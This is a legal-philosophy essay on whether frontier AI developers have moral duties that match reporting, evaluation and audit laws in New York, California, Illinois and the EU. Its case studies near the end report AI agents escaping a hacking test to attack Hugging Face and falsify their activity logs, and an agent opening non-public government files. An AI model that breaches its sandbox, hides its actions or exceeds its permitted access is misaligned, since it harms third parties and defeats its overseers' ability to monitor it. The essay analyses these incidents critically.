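If an engineer asked a company lawyer why the company has to report incidents to New York's regulators within 72 hours, the lawyer would say that the act requires it. If she asked why the act counted as law, he would say that both houses of the legislature passed it and the governor signed it. He wouldn't need to mention developers' moral duties. Legal positivists think he would be right to leave them out, because what the law is depends on social facts, such as votes, signatures and the practice of judges, and not on the law's moral merit.

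That settles only the deadline's legal validity. Positivists disagree among themselves about whether the company has any moral reason to obey.

### What makes the deadline law

Hart (1961), in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, uses the example of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law. The by-law is valid because a minister's order gave the council power to make it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law in England. No further rule makes this last rule valid. Hart calls it a rule of recognition. It exists only because judges and other officials use it to identify the law and criticise one another for departing from it. He compares doubting its validity to doubting whether the standard metre bar in Paris is the right length.

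New York has a similar chain. The act is valid because the legislature and the governor followed the state constitution, and the constitution is a source of law because judges treat it as one. American judges also rank federal law above state law, so a court could strike down the deadline for conflicting with a federal statute, but not merely because a week would have been fairer. Nobody enacted the practice at the end of the chain. Gardner writes in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)* that judges make the rule of recognition gradually and by accident, while they think they are only applying it.

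Hart says a legal system exists only if people generally obey its valid rules and its officials accept its basic rules as common standards for their work. Ordinary people may obey from fear or inertia. The requirement of general obedience applies to the system as a whole, so a single rule can be valid even if nobody follows it. If every frontier developer missed the 72-hour deadline next year, the deadline would still be law in New York.

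Hart allows for moral language in the law. For example, a judge in New York may need some moral judgement to decide when a company knew enough to make it "reasonable to believe" that an incident had happened. But in the chapter *Laws and Morals*, Hart denies that the tests for valid law must refer to morality or justice.

According to *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, Hart's critics objected that our duties can go beyond our practices. Someone whose colleagues all hide their mistakes may still have a duty to admit her own. This is a good objection to a theory that bases every duty on a social practice, but it is weaker against Hart's account of law, which needs only a practice of treating what the legislature enacts as law. New York's reporting duty can therefore exist before any developer has filed a report, even though there is hardly any practice of AI incident reporting yet.

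The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* finds no positivist who argues that people have a duty to obey a rule because it is valid. It calls baseless the accusation, sometimes made against positivists, that they believe everyone must obey the law whatever it requires. Hart thought people who see law as a moral ideal were more likely to make the mistake of assuming that a rule's validity settles whether to obey it.

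### A week by morality, 72 hours by statute

Positivists seem to derive the company's legal duty from facts about legislators and judges. This is puzzling, because David Hume argued that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to happen from claims about what does happen. Hershovitz (2015), in *The End of Jurisprudence*, describes and rejects a common reply, that a legal duty is a moral duty only "from the law's point of view". On this view, talking about your legal duties is like talking about the duties your grandmother thinks you have, and she may be wrong. Hershovitz points out that the law's point of view is much harder to identify than hers, because the law is not a person with opinions.

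Ronald Dworkin, Greenberg and Hershovitz respond that morality helps determine what our legal duties are. Suppose morality alone would allow a developer a week to report an incident, but the statute allows 72 hours, and the developer reports on the fifth day. For Hart, the developer has broken a legal duty, and whether it has done anything morally wrong is a separate matter.

Dworkin would probably agree about the breach, but for a different reason. *Law's Empire* (1986) argues that the law consists of the principles that best fit and justify a community's past political decisions. One such principle is presumably that people should be able to rely on the clear published rules of an elected legislature, which supports holding the company to 72 hours. He and Hart disagree about whether the law already has an answer when a rule is unclear. For example, a night-shift engineer might see a suspicious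 log on Friday that her managers don't read until Monday, leaving it unclear when "the company" learned the facts. If judges have no settled way of deciding this, Hart thinks the law has no answer until a court supplies one. Dworkin thinks there is already a right answer, which the court must find by asking what best justifies the statute and the law around it. If the best justification is that the state should hear of danger early, the 72 hours probably began on Friday.

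Greenberg (2016), in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, identifies legal duties with the moral duties that exist because of what legal institutions have done. He contrasts these with "paper" obligations. For example, a sociologist might say that Jews are obligated not to eat meat with milk, and mean only that Judaism treats this as an obligation. Greenberg thinks that if Americans have a legal duty to file a tax return by 15 April, it is a genuine duty, though many people think it is a duty only in the sociologist's sense.

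On his theory, the company's legal duty depends on how the statute changed its moral duties. Before the statute, a developer had no duty to follow any particular deadline within the reasonable range, and a week would have been acceptable. Then an elected legislature chose a deadline, officials prepared to enforce it, and other developers became likely to follow it. If these changes together make it wrong to wait until the fifth day, the company has a legal duty to report within 72 hours, and that duty is a moral one. Greenberg's earlier essay *The moral impact theory of law* says that we should interpret a statute by looking for the moral duties its enactment produced, not for the rule that would have been morally better beforehand.

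The resulting duty may differ from the statute's text. Greenberg imagines a statute that clearly describes one scheme, while most people follow a slightly different one, perhaps because a dominant company misread the statute early on. Suppose the largest AI developer took "72 hours" to mean three working days, its rivals copied it, and the state office scheduled its staff accordingly. Respect for the elected legislature would favour the text, but fairness and the usefulness of a common scheme might favour working days. If those reasons are weightier, the legal duty on Greenberg's theory is three working days. A positivist would ask how judges treat such conflicts, and if they follow the text, the deadline is still 72 hours, even over a holiday weekend.

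Greenberg counts only some of a law's moral effects as legal duties. When a government's law puts people in danger, others may acquire a duty to help them, but no one would call that a duty under that law. A legal duty has to arise in the way legal institutions are supposed to create duties, which for him roughly means by improving the moral situation. He admits he has no complete account of this.

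Hershovitz would drop the idea of distinctively legal duties. He thinks that legal practice gives us moral reasons and reasons of self-interest, and that we call some moral duties "legal" to indicate their source, just as we call others "family" obligations. One of his examples is a beach house rule that guests take the rubbish out when they leave. Their actual duty is probably to take it out *by* the time they leave, because the owner has no stake in the exact moment. Perhaps a report filed within an hour after a 72-hour deadline would likewise break no duty if nobody at the office would have read it sooner, though a state has better reasons than a beach house owner to insist on an exact deadline.

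Hershovitz also considers a tax for poor relief that takes more than people already owed the poor. He expects that in many such cases people would still be morally obliged to pay, because a communal commitment can make an optional act obligatory, much as a promise can. This is close to Besson's claim that law can create moral rights. If he is right, the part that law adds to the reporting duty would usually be morally binding too. But he presents the view as what he expects we would think, and supports it mainly by the comparison to promises.

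Greenberg's theory may seem remote to a practising lawyer, who finds a client's deadline by reading the statute, without weighing democracy against fairness. Lawyers with quite different moral views agree that the deadline is 72 hours. Greenberg can reply that moral reasons, such as stability and fair notice, may explain why the text should usually be decisive. This reply defends the theory, but it also means the theory would change lawyers' advice in fewer cases.

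The disagreement matters less to a company deciding what to do than it does in legal philosophy. On Hart's view, the company should ask whether to obey its legal duty, while on Greenberg's it should ask whether the statute gave it a duty. Either way, it needs to know whether the enactment gave it a moral reason to report on the third day when it could otherwise have waited until the seventh.

### Raz and the developer who knows better

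The company that fixed its deceptive model the same afternoon and thinks a report would be useless can accept that the law requires one and still wonder why that should matter.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the positivist Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if she would comply better with the reasons she already has by treating its instructions as binding than by relying on her own judgement. When an authority meets this test, its instruction replaces those reasons in her thinking. A walker who follows a guide through fog but reconsiders the route at every fork loses the benefit of having a guide.

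The test can support obedience even if the company is nearly always right. Suppose it has 100 incidents that it considers useless to report, and each report would cost $20,000 in staff time. Five of the reports would contain something another developer needed to know, and each of those five would prevent $1 million of harm. The company can't tell which five, because it hasn't seen other developers' reports. Reporting everything would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million of harm, while trusting its own judgement would mean reporting nothing and preventing none of that harm. The figures are invented, but real companies also don't know their rivals' faults, and they have an obvious motive to think their own embarrassing incidents aren't worth reporting.

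Raz thought that whether a state passes the test depends on the person and the subject. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Similarly, a developer may know much better than any official how to test its own model, while the state office can better judge which incidents matter across the industry. The state would then have more authority over reporting than over testing methods. The American statutes happen to fit this, since they let each developer write most of its own safety framework.

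Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the error may be tiny, but it is obvious at a glance. A whole-number answer could be wrong by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. Even if an instruction stops binding when it is clearly mistaken, that exception would excuse the company from reporting the same incident twice, but probably not from reporting the deceptive model. To show that a report about the model was useless, the company would have to redo the whole assessment, including the parts for which it has no information.

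Raz's test depends on reasons the company already has. Reports mostly protect strangers, so a company with no moral reason to protect them could decline to report without acting against any of its own reasons. But the test requires only a reason to help prevent injuries, which almost everyone has, and not a prior moral *duty* to report.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that the test can't show that anyone has a right to obedience. I might retire richer if I always followed my sister's investment advice, but she would have no right to give me orders about my savings. By the same argument, a company that ignores a well-designed reporting rule may be foolish or even careless without owing the state obedience. Raz himself denies that there is a general duty to obey the law, even in a just state.

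### Reporting when rivals report too

Law also changes what other people are likely to do, which can change what a company ought to do. Hershovitz gives the example of a speed limit. It is safest to drive at roughly the speed of the other cars, so if a sign leads everyone else to drive at 35 mph, each driver has a reason to do the same.

The need for coordination explains why developers should send their reports to one office in one format, but it doesn't explain the exact deadline very well. A developer that reports on the fifth day when its rivals report on the third doesn't endanger everybody the way a driver on the wrong side of the road does.

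A better model for reporting is assurance, in which each company is willing to bear a cost provided the others will. Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and that careful reporting costs each of them $2 million. If both report, the state can compare the reports and find faults the two models share, which saves each company $5 million. If only one reports, there is nothing to compare, and the reporting company also loses $1 million of business to its rival while its engineers are busy. The payoffs, in millions of dollars of profit, are:

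| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −3, B: 1 |
| **A stays silent** | A: 1, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If A expects B to report, A does better by reporting, because 3 is more than 1. If A expects B to stay silent, A does better by staying silent too. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will report. A's expected profit is then:

Reporting: 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3

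Staying silent: 1*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = *p*

Reporting is better when 6*p* − 3 > *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.6. A statute that makes A 90% sure of B gives A a good reason to report, even if A has nothing to fear from the fine.

The example so far involves only profit, so it doesn't yet give A a moral duty. Suppose the shared faults could also injure people, and the state can find them only by comparing two reports. If A reports alone, it loses $3 million and protects nobody, and it is hard to see how morality could require that. If B is going to report too, A's report completes the comparison and protects people at no net cost to A, so A now has a moral duty to report that it didn't have before the statute. The law helped to create this duty by changing what B would do, so A doesn't acquire it if B ignores the law. A promise from B that A could trust would have had the same effect as the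 law.

Companies could easily abuse this argument. It works only for precautions that are useless unless others take them too. A factory owner must repair a dangerous boiler whether or not rivals repair theirs, and a developer that knows its model will help people make poisons must do something about it, whatever its competitors do.

A harder, intermediate case arises when a careful developer would delay a release for a month of testing, but a careless rival would take its customers and expose them to greater danger. Delaying alone may then protect nobody. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead, which resembles a policy based on this fear. But the company making this prediction would profit from believing it, and the prediction may be wrong, since some customers would wait a month. Where the prediction is right, a law that delays both companies can create a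 duty that neither had alone.

Assurance also stops working if staying silent is too profitable. Suppose a silent company takes $4 million of business from a rival that reports, instead of $1 million. If B reports, A then makes $4 million by staying silent and only $3 million by reporting too, so A does better by staying silent even if it is certain that B will report. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both reported than if neither did. New York's maximum fine for a first violation would reduce A's $4 million to $3 million, making the two options equal, but only if A is certain to be caught. A still seems to have a moral reason to report, because it would earn its extra $1 million by leaving B with a loss of $6 million.

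Neither version of the story gives A much reason to file a report that adds nothing to the comparison. The public loses nothing if A keeps quiet, and because American developers file in confidence, B won't find out and stop reporting in response. Confidentiality also makes it hard for B to be sure that A is reporting. An auditor who checked each company's incident log could provide more assurance than any deadline.

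### Fair play between competitors

In a drought, the people of a village agree not to water their gardens. One woman correctly works out that watering her roses will make no difference to the reservoir, so she waters them at night. Her neighbours can still complain, because they let their own gardens die and she is drinking the water they saved.

Hart used this kind of complaint in 1955 to explain how there could be a moral duty to obey the law. He argued that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. Rawls called the corresponding duty "fair play" in a 1964 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hart's duty is provisional and doesn't extend to unfair or pointless laws.

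Fair play explains the duty to file a useless report better than assurance does. If a company's rivals have been reporting faults they had already repaired, and the company benefits from what the state learns, it can't excuse itself by saying that its own report would make no difference, because each rival could have said the same. Hart's exception applies to pointless laws. If it also applied whenever obeying a law would be pointless on one occasion, it would excuse the woman with the roses.

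The company may not benefit, and even if it does, it may owe nothing in return. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and after 138 days they tell you it is your turn to give up a day. Nozick thought you don't have to, because people can't place you under an obligation by giving you things you never asked for.

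George Klosko, in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), replied that people can owe a contribution to a scheme they never joined if its benefits are worth what they must contribute, it shares the benefits and burdens fairly, and it provides something almost nobody could do without, such as defence or public order. Protection from an AI catastrophe sounds like a benefit of this kind, but a yearly summary from which a developer learns nothing new sounds more like the street entertainment. The company's duty to its rivals therefore depends heavily on whether the state uses the reports to prevent disasters, and these laws are too new for anyone to be confident that it will.

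Fair play also implies that the company owes the duty to the wrong people. It would owe the duty to the others who have complied, so they should be able to release it. If all the large developers privately agreed that none of them need report deceptive models, none could complain of unfairness, but the public would be less safe. If the company instead paid its rivals $20,000 for each report it didn't file, that might even out the burden, but the state still wouldn't get the information. Fairness to competitors is a reason to comply, but it can't be the main one for a rule that exists to protect everybody else.

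### Simmons's denial of a general duty

A. John Simmons doubts that any of these arguments could show that most people have a duty to obey the law as such. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argued that fair play binds only those who have accepted a scheme's benefits, knowing where they come from, and that most citizens merely receive them. He also argued that few people have consented to their government, since continuing to live where they were born does not amount to consent.

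Rawls came to rely on a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to us. Simmons asks what "apply to us" means. He imagines an institute that helps philosophers and bills those who never joined for dues. The institute may be perfectly just, and its rules may be written to cover every philosopher, but that doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

Breaking many laws would still be wrong, because they forbid things that are wrong anyway or because breaking them would hurt someone. Simmons concludes that whether people should obey a law depends on its merits, and that its passage by a legislature is not enough reason by itself. A developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must therefore tell someone who can help, whether or not a statute requires it. The company with the repaired model probably has no moral duty to report it, unless the report would do some good or someone is relying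 on it.

His argument is more convincing about people than about companies. People don't choose to be born, but a company exists because somebody registered it, often to obtain limited liability, and it goes to court when a customer doesn't pay. It can also stop offering its models in New York far more easily than a family can emigrate. A frontier developer that does business there is a little like a player who enters an official chess tournament. Hershovitz thinks that player is bound by even the federation's fussiest rules, including one that requires her to make each move with one hand.

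Still, a company that uses the courts to collect a debt does not thereby agree to every rule the legislature might later make. The model developers were in business before the reporting duties existed. At most, their use of the courts gives them less reason to complain that the state has imposed rules on them without their consent.

### Conduct that is wrong only because the law forbids it

Criminal lawyers have long distinguished conduct that is wrong in itself (*mala in se*), such as murder, from conduct that is wrong only because the law prohibits it (*mala prohibita*), such as fishing without a licence. Reporting in the eightieth hour is plausibly of the second kind if morality would have allowed a week. The statutes impose civil penalties, so the warnings about overcriminalisation apply to them only in part, but they raise the same moral question of why it would be wrong to break such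 a rule.

Stuart Green argued in a 1997 article, "Why It's a Crime to Tear the Tag off a Mattress", that breaking a regulation often involves a familiar moral wrong, such as cheating or breaking a promise. The title refers to a federal law that forbids sellers, but not buyers, from removing the tag that lists a mattress's contents. In later work he described cheating as breaking a fair and fairly enforced rule to gain an advantage over someone with whom one has a cooperative relationship under that rule.

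A developer that delays a report to launch its product before a rival fits this description well. One that reports late because its only safety engineer was in hospital doesn't, and neither does one that skips a report it thinks is useless and gains nothing else by doing so. Whether breaking the rule is wrong would then depend on the company's motive, although the state office needs the report equally in all three cases.

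R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, makes a broader argument using the example of a skilled driver who may be perfectly safe at ten miles an hour above the speed limit. The limit exists because drivers are bad judges of their own skill, and Duff calls it arrogant for her to claim an exemption that she wouldn't want others to claim. Similarly, the company with the repaired model may be right that its incident isn't worth reporting, but it would presumably be alarmed if its least careful competitor decided for itself which incidents to report.

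Douglas Husak isn't satisfied that arguments of this kind justify punishment. He examined several attempts to show that people who commit *mala prohibita* act wrongly and found that they fail for many offenders. Some drivers do know that they are safe, and a little arrogance seems a poor reason to give someone a criminal record. He also points out that many offences are hybrids, with a core of real wrongdoing and an outer part that is wrong only because the law had to draw a line somewhere. The reporting duty looks like one of these, with hiding a continuing danger at its core and filing a harmless report eight hours late at its edge. Specification explains why a legislature may draw the line at 72 hours, but not why everyone who crosses it does something wrong.

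Husak's doubts are good reasons for leniency towards a late report, but they give less support to a company that never intends to file one. People who object to a law on principle usually disobey it openly, as a pacifist does when she returns her call-up papers. A developer can hardly do that here, because telling the state office that it is withholding a report about a deceptive model would reveal the incident. If the company acts on its belief that the report is useless, it has to keep the incident secret, and it may have to mislead officials or silence its own engineers to do so. Doing either would be wrong for reasons that don't depend on the statute.

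## How reporting and evaluation requirements compare with the moral duties behind them

A company that repairs a deceptive model and tells nobody would break one of several rules. A prior moral duty might justify some of the requirements in the state and EU laws but have little to do with others.

How closely a legal requirement matches a moral duty matters mainly for justifying the requirement. If the two match closely, a legislature can point to something developers already owed people. If the law requires more than the moral duty does, the legislature needs a separate reason for the extra part. A company can also obey a law that requires less than the moral duty and still wrong someone.

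| | What the law requires | Nearest prior moral duty | What the law adds | Where the law requires less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed deadlines** | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois), or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Warn promptly of a danger one has created | An exact limit, which applies even after the danger has passed | Morality may demand a warning within minutes |
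| **Reports to an agency** | File the report with a state office, in confidence | Warn the people in danger, or someone who can protect them; own up to anyone harmed | One recipient that can compare cases | Nobody has to tell the victim |
| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | Large developers: regularly summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Look for dangers in what one is doing | A regular account to the state, even when nothing has gone wrong | The company decides how searching the assessment is |
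| **Safety frameworks** | Large developers: write, publish and follow one | Take reasonable care, and be honest about it | Publication, and a fixed list of topics | A company can set itself lax thresholds |
| **Model evaluation (EU)** | Test models that pose systemic risk, including by adversarial testing | Find out whether a product is dangerous before releasing it | Documented, up-to-date methods, whether or not anyone suspects a fault | Models outside the systemic-risk category escape the duty |
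| **Independent audit (Illinois, from 2028)** | Large developers: hire an independent auditor each year; publish a summary and a redacted report | Check one's own safety work | An outsider has to do the checking | The auditor needn't decide whether a model is safe |

### Meeting the deadline and still doing wrong

A developer could learn at nine in the morning that its model is about to get someone killed, wait until eight the next morning to call the police, and still meet the 24-hour limit in all three state laws, even though the delay would be appalling.

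A developer that meets a regulatory deadline could still lose a negligence lawsuit. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain how tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never bought anything from it. Courts typically treat compliance with a safety regulation as necessary for reasonable care but not sufficient.

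The duty of reasonable care resembles a moral duty more closely than any other legal duty that binds AI developers, because it sets no fixed requirements beyond acting as a careful person would.

While a model is still dangerous, the 72-hour limit specifies how soon a company must fulfill its moral duty to warn. Once the company has fixed the fault, the law adds the whole duty to report to that moral duty. A legislature could reasonably justify the 72 hours differently in the two cases.

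A missed report might also matter to someone who has no right to sue under the statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat a company's violation of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the kind of harm the company caused. If a developer hides an incident in March and the same fault injures a man in May, he can't sue over the missing report, but his lawyer may try to use it as evidence of negligence. He would still have trouble proving that the report would have prevented his injury, because it would have gone into a confidential file.

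### What OpenAI owed Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 700 of its agents, AI systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, went beyond the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. It then disclosed the connection publicly.

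By then a warning could not have prevented the attack, but Hugging Face still needed to know who had done it, what they had taken and whether they were likely to come back. OpenAI's duty was like that of a driver who scrapes a parked car and ought to leave a note. The driver owes the car's owner an admission, and telling the highway authority is no substitute.

OpenAI seems to have fulfilled this duty fairly quickly once it knew, but it is harder to say whether it should have known sooner. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, but they looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or remedied the problem. Their investigation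 therefore could not settle whether OpenAI had neglected its duty to find out.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, which administers California's law, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His conclusion is easy to understand for most of the incidents the law lists. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the clause on loss of control applies only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. There is also no sign that the attack did the $1 billion of damage that would make it a catastrophe under the law.

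The clause on deception is less straightforward. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which could arguably count as deception outside the excluded kind of test. But the incident would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is a demanding condition, so Snow may still have been right.

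New York's act uses the same list of incidents and would presumably have produced the same answer had it been in force. Legislators fought for and won a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, but that would have made no difference here. The definition of an incident would have mattered much more. An earlier version of New York's act had a broader definition that might have covered agents acting on their own. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The amendment changed which incidents would be reported to the state, but it is hard to see how it could have changed what OpenAI owed Hugging Face.

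OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. But reporting to an EU office doesn't fulfil the moral duty to own up. Hugging Face learned what had happened because OpenAI told it, which no American incident-reporting rule required.

Tasioulas allows the law to require less than morality when a matter is outside the law's proper scope or when legislating would make things worse. Neither reason seems to justify leaving out a duty to tell an identified company that the developer's agents have broken into its servers. Meeting that duty would take little effort and would intrude on nobody's private life. Someone who thinks AI safety law should give effect to prior moral duties ought to regard the omission as serious.

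A defender of the practice-based view would criticise the threshold for another reason. If the law exists to produce evidence about AI risks, as Ziosi suggests, then the state should want to know when several hundred agents slip out of a test together. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for an incident such as an employee losing a laptop, but less convincing for a loss of control, which is the kind of event the statute was written to detect.

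The first criticism leads to an amendment requiring developers to inform their victims, and the second to one requiring them to inform the state and perhaps one another. In August, OpenAI asked for something closer to the second. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security. OpenAI could do this monitoring without a law, but it may want one because its rivals would then have to bear the same cost, or because asking for regulation looks good after an embarrassing summer.

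### The files on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI later called its own response "not good enough".

OpenAI had a duty to tell the government within a few days of finding out, because the government was in the best position to work out what the files contained, secure the portal and contact anyone whose details might have been exposed. Telling it would have burdened OpenAI very little. If the files held personal information, OpenAI had the same duty to the people concerned, whom it could probably reach only through the government.

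The government waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Even 10 days is more than three times New York's limit. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit only if it found out on or after 26 August.

But no such limit applied. Under the state laws, opening non-public files is a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or enormous damage. Under the EU's rules on serious incidents, developers report to European authorities, so even if those rules covered the case, a prompt report would not by itself have told anyone in Canberra. Data-breach laws usually bind the organisation that holds the data, which can report only the intrusions it knows about.

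The moral duty here was therefore stricter than any of the AI reporting laws. OpenAI's apology fits this, since the company seems to have admitted to something other than missing a statutory deadline. But the apology is weak evidence, because companies also apologise to calm their critics.

A defender of the practice-based view could point to a related practice in software security, where people who find a flaw in someone else's software are generally expected to tell the owner before the public. That practice may help settle how OpenAI should have told the government and what it should have included, but the duty to tell it at all doesn't seem to depend on the practice. Without that practice, a company whose agent had gone through a government's files would still owe that government an explanation.

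The case also shows why a fixed deadline can help even when morality already requires speed. If a company only has to act "promptly," it can keep taking another week to check the facts, with a plausible reason each time. A deadline removes that discretion, which is useful for conscientious companies as well as careless ones.

However, a reporting deadline would not have helped in June or July, when OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. Even New York's 72-hour period doesn't start until the company has some reason to think an incident has happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had an obvious reason to search its records for similar episodes, and its duty at that point was to investigate.

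### Why liability can make companies prefer not to know

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of being sued can discourage a company from looking for dangers before they hurt anyone.

A company that tests its model creates a record. If the model later injures someone, the record may help the victim prove that the model was the cause. It may also prove that the company knew of the risk, which can expose the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. If the company never ran the test, the victim's lawyer has much less evidence to find. Ramakrishnan accepts that a record of testing can also help the defence, as evidence of care. Both sides have made arguments of this kind in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. His family alleges that OpenAI released the chatbot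 over the objections of some of its own safety researchers, and OpenAI replies that it tested the chatbot thoroughly.

An invented example shows how the incentive works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault which, if nobody fixes it, will do $500 million of harm. A test that would find the fault costs $2 million, and fixing it costs $30 million. If the company skips the test, its victims have only a 5% chance of proving in court that the model was responsible. If it runs the test and finds the fault, it will have to fix it, because its own records would make the victims' case easy. The company's expected costs are:

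Testing: $2 million + 10% × $30 million = $5 million

Not testing: 10% × 5% × $500 million = $2.5 million

The company saves $2.5 million by remaining ignorant, while everyone else faces an expected loss of $50 million and will recover hardly any of it. A legal duty to run the test would change the company's decision only if the expected penalty for skipping it were more than $2.5 million, which is higher than the maximum penalty for a first violation in any of the three states.

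Ramakrishnan says this happens with dangerous products generally and is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances. He thinks it is worse for AI. Regulators can demand tests and recalls from makers of chemicals and cars, but AI developers have had little regulation of that kind, and they employ most of the people who understand the technology. If they don't investigate a risk, there may be nobody else who can.

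Making companies pay for all the harm they cause, even when they weren't careless, wouldn't solve the problem, because victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused their injury. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish its model's weights for anyone to download. If it does, victims of a later cyberattack would find it harder to show which model the attacker used than if the attacker had gone through the company's own service, which can keep logs. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the company's legal risk even though it is the more dangerous way to release the model.

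Bankruptcy creates a second gap. In another of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion is worried about a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes:

- a basic one for $10 million, which lowers the risk from 2% to 1%;
- an advanced one for $50 million, which lowers it to 0.5%;
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which lowers it to 0.1%.

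Moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs another $40 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm (0.5% of $200 billion), so Learned Hand's test plainly requires it. The test also requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. If it had to pay for any catastrophe regardless of fault, the advanced programme would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion), which is less than the extra $40 million, so it would stop at the basic programme. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law does better, because a developer that takes more care has a better chance of persuading a jury to excuse it, but he still regards the problem as severe.

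A statute requiring the comprehensive programme would require only what the developer already owed under Hand's test. It would still be useful, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give the developer enough reason to do what it ought to do anyway. A legal duty can therefore be needed even when it has a complete moral foundation.

Negligence law matches the moral duty of care more closely than any of the AI statutes do, but if Ramakrishnan is right, it discourages companies from fulfilling their moral duty to find out what their products can do. If so, a legislature can't work out what to enact just by listing developers' moral duties, which is awkward for anyone who wants the law to copy morality. Tasioulas can accept this, since he allows legal duties that merely help people comply with moral ones.

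Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their activities, and must empower independent parties to check that they do. He considers less intrusive reforms, such as extra damages against a company that hurts someone after failing to look for the danger. He doubts these would be enough, partly because they too apply only after harm has occurred and can't take more from a company than it owns.

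His evidence about corporate behaviour comes mostly from other industries. He doesn't identify an AI developer that cancelled a test because its lawyers were nervous, and he warns against assuming that these companies care only about money. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed embarrassing incidents this summer, and California's Attorney General announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack. But we can't infer from disclosed incidents how many others companies kept to themselves or never noticed. The argument requires only that some developers will sometimes look less hard than they should, which seems very likely.

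The statute also doesn't require a prior moral duty. Someone who thinks developers have such a duty can argue that the law should enforce it because lawsuits don't. Someone who agrees with Buchanan can argue that the public badly needs the information and only developers can supply it. Both would support the same statute, though the first would find it harder to justify tests whose only use was to educate other companies.

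### Testing, writing it down and letting someone check

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other existing law to the duty Ramakrishnan wants. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised, up-to-date methods and to document their adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The moral duty to investigate normally depends on some reason for suspicion, whereas the Act's requirements depend mainly on a model's size, measured by the computing used to train it.

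Large general-purpose models often acquire abilities that nobody planned, so size is itself a reason for some suspicion. Some of these models will turn out to be harmless, and testing them will have been unnecessary, but a developer can't know that without testing. The EU's testing duty therefore mostly specifies a moral duty that developers already had. The required documentation also makes it harder for a company to protect itself by keeping no records.

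The American laws are weaker on this point. A large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide, quotes this wording from the statute. A company that did little assessment would therefore have little to report. It can't ignore the risks of internal use completely, because its published framework has to cover them, but it decides how thoroughly to assess them. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, which suggests that companies shouldn't have so much discretion over internal use.

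The law goes beyond the moral duty by requiring summaries at regular intervals. A farmer with a dam above a village ought to inspect it and warn the village if it starts to leak. She probably doesn't owe the council a letter every three months saying that the dam is fine. But if the law requires the letter, the council has a chance to ask questions before anything leaks, and it will notice if the letters stop.

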